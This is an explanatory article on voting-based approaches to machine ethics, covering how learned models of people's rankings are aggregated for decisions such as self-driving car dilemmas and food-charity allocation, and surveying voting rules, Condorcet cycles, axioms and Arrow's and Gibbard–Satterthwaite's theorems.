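# Voting rules for machine ethical decisions when people's preferences are uncertain or changing

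## Why let people's rankings decide a machine's ethical choice?

In a voting-based approach to machine ethics, an autonomous system chooses between ethically contested actions by combining many people's rankings of them. People may state those rankings themselves, or a learned model may predict them. The approach combines machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents should make moral decisions, with computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Researchers proposed it in the mid-2010s, and by 2019 one group had used it to design an allocation algorithm for a food charity.

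That charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. When a grocery store calls with food that is about to expire, a dispatcher at the charity picks a recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe in *WeBuildAI* how distance and need can conflict in these choices. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the one in greatest need. Sending it to the neediest recipient can lengthen the drive and make volunteers harder to find. At the time of the study, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because dispatchers often chose for convenience. With better data, a dispatcher would know how far away a pantry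 is and how poor its neighbourhood is, but she would still have to judge how many extra miles to send a volunteer to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

The better-known example in this literature is a self-driving car with failed brakes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) opens with a version of it. If the car keeps going straight, it hits a wall and its three passengers die, including a young girl. If it swerves, it runs into an athlete who is walking his dog across the road against a red light, and both the man and the dog die.

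### The missing moral theory

A designer would not need a vote if nearly everyone accepted one moral theory and a computer could apply it. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) found limits in each of the three main schools of Western moral philosophy as a basis for software. Deontology treats morality as a system of rights and duties, and its rules are easy to implement but can be rigid. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, which requires complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue ethics bases good conduct on a trained character, but nobody has a clear criterion for training a machine in it. Written rules of any origin also sometimes produce an unacceptable outcome when applied strictly, and sometimes no rule covers the case at hand.

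Greene and colleagues also thought that fully implementing any of the three would take something like general intelligence, since a machine with the rule "don't lie" must first recognise which statements are lies. AI systems have become much more capable in this respect since 2016, but people still disagree about morality. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) find no moral theory with enough consensus to serve as a foundation, and they count this among the reasons why designers turn to aggregating people's judgments. They criticise this approach because, in their view, it relocates the moral choices instead of avoiding them, but they agree with its proponents about the lack of consensus.

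As far as Noothigattu and colleagues know, Greene and colleagues were the first to connect computational social choice with ethical decision making. They considered groups of people and machines that decide together, and asked whether ethical principles could enter such a decision as the preferences of an extra "dummy" participant. They warned that adding up preferences alone may produce outcomes that follow no ethical principle, and they wanted the procedure to include ethical and safety constraints.

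A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to what others then built. They observed that people disagree about which factors matter morally, and even more about which matters most. Some people think lying to protect a family member is wrong, while others think it is required. In kidney exchanges, where algorithms already match patients with donors, it is unclear whether a patient's past gift to medical research should count. It may be enough for a moral AI system to know how much different groups value each factor, without settling on one true answer. The designer could then adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or try "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives".

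Conitzer and colleagues gave a second reason for aggregating, independent of the lack of an agreed theory: the combined judgment may be morally better than any single person's because individual mistakes cancel out. This can work only for mistakes that differ from person to person. In the same paper, they note that the wording of a dilemma, or its place in a sequence, can shift people's answers in a consistent direction. If every voter reads the same wording, averaging does not remove that bias.

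The two reasons imply different purposes for the vote. It can be a way to act when people disagree and no theory can settle the matter, or a measurement in which votes are noisy readings of a right answer. Researchers draw on both ideas. Noothigattu and colleagues start from a remark in earlier research on fairness that, when true ethical principles are unavailable, designers must use an approximation on which society agrees. They then ask how society could agree when ethicists cannot, and answer that aggregated opinions can be used instead. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, want solutions as close as possible to an "approximate" true principle, but they also want to give designers reasons to justify a system's decisions, an aim that makes sense even if there is no moral truth to approximate.

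### Options, rankings, profiles and rules

An option is an action the machine could take, such as giving today's bread to a particular recipient or making a particular manoeuvre with the car. Much of the literature calls this an "alternative". A ranking lists the options from best to worst in one voter's view. A profile consists of all the voters' rankings. An aggregation rule, or voting rule, takes a profile and returns the winning option, or several if they tie.

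Lee and colleagues illustrate these terms with two voters and three options. One voter ranks *a* above *b* above *c*; the other ranks *b* above *c* above *a*. Under the Borda count, an option receives one point for every option ranked below it. Option *a* gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, *b* gets 1 + 2 = 3, and *c* gets 0 + 1 = 1, so *b* wins. If only first places counted, *a* and *b* would tie. Because the same rankings can produce different results under different rules, whoever picks the rule has some influence over the result.

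If it does not matter who holds which ranking, a profile can record just the share of voters who hold each one. Here, half of the voters hold one ranking and half hold the other. The share of voters with a given ranking is also the probability that a voter drawn at random has it, so the design that follows can replace the ballots with a statistical model that assigns probabilities to rankings.

### From comparisons to a decision

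Noothigattu and colleagues' design has four steps: collect comparisons, learn a model of each voter, merge the models, and aggregate preferences when a decision is needed.

Nobody can rank in advance every accident a car might face, and there are infinitely many if a passenger's age is treated as continuous. The designer therefore describes each option by features such as the number of victims and their age, sex, health and species. The designer then asks people to compare options two at a time, perhaps a few dozen pairs per person. For the food charity, the features include travel distance, the poverty rate around the recipient and the time since its last donation.

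The system then estimates a weight for every feature from one voter's answers. An option's typical score for that voter is *β · x*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, where *x* is the list of the option's features and *β* is the list of the voter's weights. Suppose a voter's weights are plus 2 for every ten percentage points of poverty and minus 1 for every mile of driving. A pantry eight miles away in an area with 50% poverty scores 10 − 8 = 2. A church kitchen one mile away in an area with 10% poverty scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the pantry ranks first in this voter's model. Another voter has the same weight for poverty but minus 2 for every mile. For her, the pantry scores 10 − 16 = −6 and the kitchen scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the kitchen ranks first.

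People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model adds a random element to each score. It then assigns a probability to every possible ranking of any finite set of options, including options that no voter has ever compared. Such a model is called a permutation process.

A car in an emergency has a split second to decide, too little time to consult millions of voters' models one by one, so the designers average the weights beforehand and store a single summary model. In the example, the average weight on distance is −1.5 per mile, so the pantry scores 10 − 12 = −2, the kitchen scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the merged model favours the kitchen. Counting the two voters' preferred options would have produced a tie. The average breaks it because the second voter's weights set the two recipients' scores much further apart, so averaging weights can give a different result from counting rankings.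 Noothigattu and colleagues present the summary model as an approximation of the voters' collective preferences, and they tested how often it leads to a different winner.

Only the last step happens at the moment of decision. The machine faces a handful of options, the summary model supplies a preference profile over them, and an aggregation rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of model they chose, a large family of rules accepts the option with the highest typical score, which makes this step very fast.

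When there is more time to decide, a system can skip the merging step. In the food charity's system, each stakeholder's model ranks all possible recipients for each donation, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a dispatcher sees the resulting list as a recommendation. Procaccia (2026), who co-wrote both the car and the food studies, teaches this shorter version as "virtual democracy" in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, with data collection, learning and aggregation as its three steps.

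### After technical and legal ways out

Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not determine what to do. For example, a car that can still stop would do so without using the vote. The researchers also hope that designers will add explicit ethical or legal principles over time, starting with simple settings where such principles are easier to write down. The principles would not have to cover every case, because the system could always fall back on the vote.

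This goes some way towards meeting the warning from Greene and colleagues, since a constraint that comes first cannot be outvoted. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, draw a similar line. Law, regulation and safety requirements form an outer envelope, and people's varying ethical preferences matter only inside it. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Airspace rules bind it absolutely, while the balance between data quality, the privacy of nearby residents and disturbance to wildlife is open to legitimate disagreement. (They would have the affected parties' preferences negotiated, not put to a vote.)

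In practice, the law both limits the vote and is one of the considerations within it, since one of the features that voters judged in the car data was whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For the food charity, legal and technical limits exclude little, because giving the bread to either of two eligible recipients is lawful and technically easy, so the vote settles most of the ethical question.

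### What can be uncertain, and what can change

Textbook voting theory usually assumes that every voter submits a complete ranking of a few candidates. Greene and colleagues pointed out that AI applications often violate this assumption, because the options can far outnumber the voters and preferences may be missing or imprecise. In the car data, a voter answered about 14 comparisons on average, while the number of possible accidents is unlimited. The designer must either use an aggregation rule that works with partial rankings or fill in the missing preferences.

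Filling in the rest introduces prediction error, the difference between a person's ranking and the ranking that a learned model attributes to that person. Procaccia compares two profiles, the true one and a noisy one, and asks that the voting rule return the same result from both. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because in theory it is somewhat robust to this kind of noise. Collecting more answers from each voter reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The car data don't include the probability or degree of harm, so if a voter cares about those, more comparisons between the same features won't reveal it.

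A model that is right about a person can also become wrong because she changes her mind. During the study, some of the food charity's stakeholders found that their beliefs had shifted after they wrote down explicit rules for the algorithm. They gave a new set of comparisons, and the researchers used it to retrain their models. Autili and colleagues expect such shifts throughout a system's life. How much disturbance to wildlife people accept from the drone, for example, may depend on the season, the location and the mood of the community. It is hard to tell from the data alone whether someone has changed her mind or answered carelessly. The learning step treats each answer as a random draw around fixed weights, so it handles a voter's well-reasoned reversal as mere inconsistency.

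The available options can also change while every ranking stays fixed, as when a recipient closes for the day or a lane is blocked. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a profile in which removing two losing options changes the Borda winner. Fioravanti and colleagues call a rule stable if removing losing options never changes the winner. They motivate this property by the need to decide well with missing or noisy information, but their formal definition covers only the removal of options. A stable rule could still give a different answer when a few predicted rankings are wrong.

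Even if everyone gave complete, accurate and unchanging rankings, doubt about which moral theory is right would remain. A designer may be unsure whether to judge the car's options by the number of lives saved or by a duty not to steer into a bystander, and surveying other people might not resolve her doubt. Baum and Slavkovik therefore distinguish aggregating different people's judgments from aggregating under moral uncertainty, though the formal tools overlap. If the designer has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 in the first view and 0.4 in the second, she can rank the options under each view and treat the credences as shares of the vote.

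## How do majority and positional rules turn rankings into a choice?

Suppose eleven stakeholders of a food charity rank three possible recipients of a delivery, *a*, *b* and *c*. Four rank *a* above *b* above *c*, written *a > b > c*. Two hold *b > a > c*, three hold *b > c > a*, and two hold *c > a > b*. Positional rules use each recipient's place on each ballot. Majority-based rules compare recipients two at a time and count how many people prefer one to the other. The two methods lead to different winners for this set of rankings, which Fioravanti and colleagues credit to Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah's *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*

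### Counting places

The places in the eleven ballots add up as follows.

| Option | First places | Second places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| *b* | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| *c* | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. With *m* options, the designer sets weights α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ, and an option receives αⱼ points from every voter who ranks it in place *j*. The option with the highest total wins. If the profile records shares of voters instead of numbers, every total shrinks by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

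Plurality, the rule used in most ordinary elections, has the weights (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places matter, and *b* wins with 5, against 4 for *a* and 2 for *c*. Antiplurality has the weights (1, …, 1, 0). Every place except the last is worth the same, so the option with the fewest last places wins, which is again *b*, with 2. With three options, the Borda count has the weights (2, 1, 0) and gives *b* 5 × 2 + 4 = 14 points, *a* 4 × 2 + 4 = 12 and *c* 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

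Other weights would not put *a* ahead of *b*. The two leading options have the same number of second places, but *b* has one more first place and one fewer last place, so it leads *a* by α₁ − α₃ whatever a second place is worth.

Bucklin's rule also uses places, but without points. It first counts only first places. If no option has a majority of the voters, it adds second places, then third places, and so on until some option does. Here a majority is six of the eleven voters, and no option has six first places. After second places are added, *b* has 9 voters, *a* has 8 and *c* has 5. In the version that Fioravanti and colleagues define, all options that reach a majority at the same stage win, so *a* and *b* tie. A version that broke the tie by the larger count would pick *b*.

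### Counting pairs

A pairwise majority comparison counts how many voters prefer each of two options to the other, ignoring the rest of the ballot. The four *a > b > c* voters and the two *c > a > b* voters prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5. It also beats *c* by 6 to 5, and *b* beats *c* by 9 to 2. An option that beats each of the others is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785. The Condorcet winner in this profile is *a*, although no positional scoring rule selects it.

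The following four rules all choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. They differ in how they use the comparisons when there isn't one.

Copeland's rule gives an option one point for every option it beats and subtracts one for every option that beats it. Here *a* scores 2, *b* scores 0 and *c* scores −2. The size of a majority makes no difference, so *b*'s win by seven votes counts as much as *a*'s win by one.

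Minimax, which Noothigattu and colleagues call maximin, uses the size of each defeat. It finds each option's heaviest defeat and picks the option for which that defeat is smallest. Option *b* loses to *a* by one vote, and *c* loses to *b* by seven. Option *a* has no defeat, so minimax picks it.

Kemeny's rule picks the top option of the ranking that best fits the ballots. The best fit is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of options the other way round. The ranking *a > b > c* has 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 disagreements, because five voters put *b* above *a*, five put *c* above *a* and two put *c* above *b*. The next best ranking, *b > a > c*, has 13, so the rule picks *a*. Three options have only six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so software needs a faster method than checking them all.

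The Schwartz rule, in the definition that Fioravanti and colleagues use, returns the smallest non-empty group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group. In this profile the group contains only *a*. In others it can contain every option, and the machine still needs a way to choose among them.

### What each count leaves out

Six voters prefer *a* to *b* and five prefer *b* to *a*, yet *b* finishes two Borda points ahead because of where the voters rank *c*. All six who prefer *a* rank *b* directly below it, so each gives *a* a one-point advantage. Of the five who prefer *b*, two rank *a* directly below it, which gives *b* a one-point advantage each, and three put *c* in between, which gives *b* a two-point advantage each. In total, *b* gains 2 + 6 = 8 points on *a* and loses 6.

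A pairwise count treats all eleven preferences between *a* and *b* as equal, whether or not another option is ranked between them. This may discard useful information, because someone who ranks *b* first and *a* last may care more about the difference than someone who ranks them side by side. But the gap between two options in a ranking also depends on which other options are available. If *c* closes for the day, nobody can rank it between *a* and *b*, and the Borda count picks *a* by 6 to 5.

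Positional totals lose different information, because they don't record which places belong to the same ballot. Another eleven people might hold these rankings: three *a > b > c*, one *a > c > b*, three *b > a > c*, two *b > c > a*, one *c > a > b* and one *c > b > a*. Each option has as many first, second and last places as in the table above, so every positional scoring rule and Bucklin's rule return the same result. But six of the eleven now prefer *b* to *a*, and *b* is the Condorcet winner.

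The Borda count is closer to the majority-based rules than this suggests. An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across all its pairwise comparisons. In the original profile, *a* receives 6 + 6 = 12 votes and *b* receives 5 + 9 = 14. Because the Borda count adds these votes up, *b*'s large majority over *c* makes up for its narrow loss to *a*. A Condorcet winner, by contrast, must win each comparison separately.

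### When majorities go round in a circle

Sometimes no option wins all its comparisons. The standard example has three voters with the rankings *a > b > c*, *b > c > a* and *c > a > b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. The majorities form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) recount in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that scholars forgot it for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow took it up again around 1950.

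The three-voter case is symmetrical, so a rule that treats voters and options equally must declare a tie. A cycle among nine voters is more informative. Suppose four rank the options *b > c > a*, three rank them *a > b > c*, and two rank them *c > a > b*. Then *a* beats *b* by 5 to 4, *b* beats *c* by 7 to 2, and *c* beats *a* by 6 to 3.

Copeland's rule does not pick a winner here because each option wins one pairwise contest and loses one. The Schwartz set contains all three options. Bucklin's rule also produces a tie, because no option has five first places and all three have at least five once second places are added.

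The Borda count gives *b* 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 points, and *a* and *c* 8 each. Minimax also picks *b*, because its heaviest defeat is by one vote, compared with three for *a* and five for *c*. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking *b > c > a*, which has the fewest disagreements, 2 + 5 + 3 = 10. The runner-up, *a > b > c*, has 12, and the other four have between 13 and 17.

So three quite different procedures agree on *b*, although five of the nine voters prefer *a* to *b*. A designer who announced this result would have to admit that a majority wanted to replace the winner with a particular other option. In a cycle, though, the same is true of every possible choice. If the machine chose *a*, six voters would prefer *c*, and if it chose *c*, seven would prefer *b*. Minimax picks *b* because the majority against it is the smallest, and Kemeny's ranking overrides that same majority because overriding either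 of the others would contradict more voters. A stricter standard, under which a rule may never choose an option without also choosing whatever beats it, would force the rule to return all three. (That standard and its relation to the classical impossibility theorems belong to the study of voting axioms.)

A school board election in Oakland, California, had the same structure in 2022. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Minimax picks Hutchinson because his only defeat is the narrowest of the three. He also won the actual election, although officials first declared Resnick the winner because of a software error. The election used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters'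 next choices.

### How often cycles occur

If people ranked options at random, cycles would be fairly common. One standard model treats every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings of three options as equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1 in 16 chance under this model that a very large electorate has no Condorcet winner. More options make cycles more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain random models of people's preferences over a language model's responses, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. However, a cycle can occur among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner, and a machine that needs only one winner can ignore such a cycle.

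Political preferences are far from random. As late as 2001, Kurrild-Klitgaard's *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* presented a cycle in a poll on Danish voters' preferred prime minister as the first real example from a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella have since looked for cycles in surveys of 424,413 respondents, taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates, given on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like, into rankings. They found no cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011.

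The Peruvian cycle is doubtful. Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents to see how much the result depended on who happened to take part. About 74% of the Peruvian samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the samples had a cycle.

Real elections also usually have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found one in all but 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections they examined. The two American exceptions were Oakland and a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, where voters could not rank all five candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out that the Minneapolis cycle might have vanished if they could.

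Rates this low may not carry over to small groups. Todd and Volić also analysed 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with one averaged 33 ballots and 9 choices. Part of the difference must come from ties, which are common when few people vote, but the figure doesn't separate ties from cycles.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) drew 500 elections, each with 15 options and 30 voters, from each of several datasets, such as sports results, music charts and city rankings. In 86% of these elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, some option lost to none of the others but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to another, so the majorities must have formed a cycle.

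Most of the "voters" in this collection are not people. In the city rankings, each voter is a quality-of-life indicator. Only 37% of those elections had an outright Condorcet winner, and another 28% had an option that was merely undefeated. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language model evaluation, where the voters are measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. The search covered all such sets and counted any cycle, so those 51 subjects may still have had a best model. Still, conflicting criteria evidently produce cycles far more easily than voters in national elections do.

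Barbaro and Kurella attribute the low political rates to one or a few lines of conflict shaping most voters' views of parties. If the options lie on a single line and each voter prefers options closer to her favourite, an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle. With three options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, whereas in the nine-voter profile every option is somebody's last choice. Only 1.3% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections had such a strict order, but most of the others still had a Condorcet winner.

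None of these studies covers rankings of ethical options for a machine. The food charity's stakeholders weigh several criteria, so there is less reason to expect their views to fall on one line. If the panel is small, ties will add to the problem. For such a system, the figures from online polls and from rankings by several criteria are therefore a more cautious guide than the rate of under 1% in public elections.

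### How often the rules disagree

Voting rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner, as the eleven-voter profile shows. In Boehmer and Schaar's elections that had one, the Borda count and plurality each chose it 88% of the time, and instant-runoff voting chose it 94% of the time. On the Formula 1 data, where each voter is a race or a lap, the Borda count's rate fell to 77%.

Boehmer and Schaar also compared the winners under five rules: plurality, plurality with a runoff between the top two, instant-runoff voting, Borda and Copeland. Across all elections, agreement between two rules ranged from 74% for Borda and plurality to 96% for the two runoff rules. In elections without an outright Condorcet winner, the two runoff rules still agreed 82% of the time, but agreement between every other pair was 27 to 48 percentage points lower than across all elections. The earlier finding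 that voting rules rarely differ in practice thus seems to depend largely on there being a Condorcet winner that most rules select.

Voting rules have also clearly disagreed in a few public elections. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, plurality would have chosen the Republican Kurt Wright, and instant-runoff voting chose the Progressive Bob Kiss. The Democrat Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, meaning that majorities preferred him to each rival, but he had too few first places to reach the final round. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, had the fewest first places of the three candidates, so instant-runoff voting eliminated him first. However, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that instant-runoff voting almost always selects the Condorcet winner in American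 elections.

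## Which properties can such a rule have together?

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by general properties, called axioms, because there are no agreed right answers to test the rules against. Ten of these axioms matter most for a machine. Most of the definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

- *Anonymity*: the result depends only on how many people hold each ranking, so a donor's ranking counts for no more than a volunteer's.
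- *Neutrality*: if two options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result, so a car has no built-in bias towards staying in its lane.
- *Pareto efficiency*: an option cannot win if everyone prefers the same other option to it, so the machine never does something that all voters consider worse than another available action.
- *Monotonicity*: a winner still wins if some voters move it up and change nothing else, so a manoeuvre cannot lose by becoming more popular.
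- *Condorcet consistency*: a Condorcet winner always wins, so the machine takes the action that beats every other by majority whenever there is one.
- *Reinforcement*: if two separate groups of voters have winners in common, the combined group elects exactly those, so pooling data from two cities cannot overturn a result on which both agree.
- *Participation*: nobody gets a result she likes less by taking part, so no one has reason to regret answering the survey.
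- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two, so the machine can compare two recipients without knowing what people think of a third.
- *Independence of near-copies* (or "clones"): adding an option that every voter ranks right next to an existing one does not affect whether the others win, so it makes no difference whether the software lists a swerve once or at two slightly different angles.
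- *Strategy-proofness*: no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, so honest answers are always safe.

### Which rules have which properties

Every rule in the table is anonymous and neutral as long as it may return ties. None satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and none is strategy-proof with three or more options. The rules differ on the other six properties.

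The table includes one new rule, which Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed in *Split Cycle*. In every majority cycle, the rule discards the defeat with the smallest margin, and any option with no remaining defeats wins. The participation column assumes that the machine breaks ties using a fixed order of the options.

| Rule | Pareto | Monotonicity | Condorcet | Reinforcement | Participation | Near-copies |
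|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Borda | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bucklin | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Instant-runoff | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Schwartz | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

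An example with three voters shows that the Schwartz rule fails Pareto efficiency. Suppose they rank four options *b > d > c > a*, *a > b > d > c* and *c > a > b > d*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, *d* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, so the rule returns all four. A machine that broke this tie at random might choose *d*, even though every voter prefers *b* to *d*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters in which extra support makes an option lose. Six voters hold *a > b > c*, five *c > a > b*, four *b > c > a* and two *b > a > c*. Under instant-runoff voting, *c* has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and *a* then beats *b* by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move *a* to first place, *b* is eliminated instead and *c* beats *a* by 9 to 8.

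Near-copies of an option matter more in machine decisions than in elections, because software generates the machine's options. Suppose three of five stakeholders prefer a pantry to a kitchen. The pantry then wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2. If the list also contains a second kitchen that everyone ranks just below the first, the first kitchen wins with 7 points, against 6 for the pantry and 2 for the second kitchen.

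Under plurality, copies take votes from each other. Holliday and Pacuit use Florida's presidential vote in 2000, where George W. Bush led Al Gore by 537 votes and Ralph Nader received 97,488. If every voter had ranked Gore and Nader side by side, removing Nader would have given Gore the state. (They concede that some real voters surely placed Bush between the two.)

More strangely, minimax can choose an option that loses to every other option. Suppose five of nine voters prefer any swerve to braking, but there are three ways to swerve, and the majorities among them form a cycle, each by 6 votes to 3. Braking loses to each swerve by one vote, while each swerve loses to another by three. Minimax therefore chooses braking, because its worst defeat is the smallest.

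### Arrow's theorem

No row in the table has a "yes" in every column. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, proved around 1950 that some such conflicts are unavoidable. He considered procedures that produce a full collective ranking instead of only a winner. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are more than two options and a finite number of voters, and no procedure meets all of these conditions:

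1. It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
4. No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others think.
5. The collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on the individual rankings of *x* and *y*.

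Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition, and the Borda count fails only the fifth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, seven voters give *a*, *b* and *c* Borda scores of 15, 14 and 13, while a fourth option is last on every ballot. Four voters then move the fourth option up without changing how they order the other three. It still comes last overall, but the scores of *a*, *b* and *c* become 11, 12 and 13, which reverses their order.

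A standard proof of the theorem examines which groups of voters can impose their preferences. Suppose the members of a group rank *a* above *b*, everyone else ranks *b* above *a*, and the collective ranking puts *a* above *b*. Now suppose the members rank *a > b > c*, and everyone else puts *b* above both *a* and *c*. The collective ranking still puts *a* above *b*, by condition 5, and it puts *b* above *c* because every voter does. It must therefore put *a* above *c*. The other voters were free to order *a* and *c* either way, so the collective ranking puts *a* above *c* whenever all the group's members do. Similar steps extend this result to every pair.

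The group of all voters always gets its way, by condition 3. Suppose the smallest group that always does has at least two members, and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank *a > b > c*, the second *b > c > a*, and everyone outside the group *c > a > b*, which is the Condorcet paradox with groups in place of single voters. Both parts prefer *b* to *c*, so the collective ranking has *b* above *c*. If it also has *a* above *c*, the first part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers *c* to *a*. Otherwise *b* is above *a*, and the second part has prevailed alone. Either way, a smaller group gets its way on one pair, and therefore on every pair, which contradicts the assumption that the original group was the smallest. The smallest group must therefore be one person, who is a dictator.

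Condition 5, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is easy to confuse with option-set stability. Independence compares two preference profiles over the same options, while option-set stability compares the choice before and after some options disappear. Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the vote, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody's preferences change in this example.

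Weakening the second condition does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the collective ranking only has to be consistent in its strict preferences, the other conditions lead to an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group whose members can impose any preference they all share, and each member can veto any collective preference that contradicts her own.

### Honest answers

A machine needs only a winner, not a collective ranking, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also limits rules that choose a single winner. Suppose a rule returns exactly one winner for every profile, and there are at least three options, each of which wins under some profile. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins.

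In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, Endriss (2024) derives this result from the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that, under the same assumptions about winners, only a dictatorship is strongly monotonic. A rule is strongly monotonic if a winner keeps winning as long as no voter moves another option above it. Every strategy-proof rule is strongly monotonic, so it must be a dictatorship under those assumptions. Allowing ties doesn't remove the difficulty, because John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a similar result for rules that can return several winners.

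Under the Borda count, a voter can gain by submitting a false ballot. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with five voters and four options, *c* wins with 10 points against 9 for *a*. One voter's true ranking is *a > c > b > d*. If she reports *a > b > d > c* instead, *c* drops to 8 points and *a*, her favourite, wins. To do the same in a system with learned models, she would have to answer the comparison questions as if she disliked *c*.

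### Pooling voters or respecting majorities

Reinforcement and Condorcet consistency are both attractive, but no rule satisfies both. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that the positional scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Continuity means that if one group elects *a* and another elects *b*, adding enough copies of the first group to the second makes *a* win.

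Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because points add up, so an option with the highest total in both groups also has the highest total overall. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other kind of rule has all four properties. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) survey more than forty such results in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*. They also list a set of conditions that only the Borda count satisfies: neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness (a lone voter gets her favourite) and cancellation (if every pair of options ties, all options win).

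A Condorcet-consistent rule must fail reinforcement, as an example with two panels shows. On the first panel, two people hold *a > b > c*, two *b > c > a* and two *c > a > b*. On the second, one person holds *a > b > c* and two hold *b > a > c*, so *b* is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the rule also counts *b* among the winners on the first panel. By reinforcement, *b* alone should then win when the panels merge. But among all nine people, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose *a*. The first panel is symmetrical, so a rule that chose *a* or *c* there would face the same contradiction with a different second panel.

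The mathematician Donald Saari concludes from examples like this that a Condorcet winner should not always win. In his view, the six rankings on the first panel cancel out, so only the second panel's preference for *b* should count. Defenders of majority rule can answer that four of the six people on the first panel prefer *a* to *b*, and that the symmetry of their rankings doesn't cancel this preference. The two sides disagree about whether a ranking of three options is a single opinion or a set of separate pairwise opinions.

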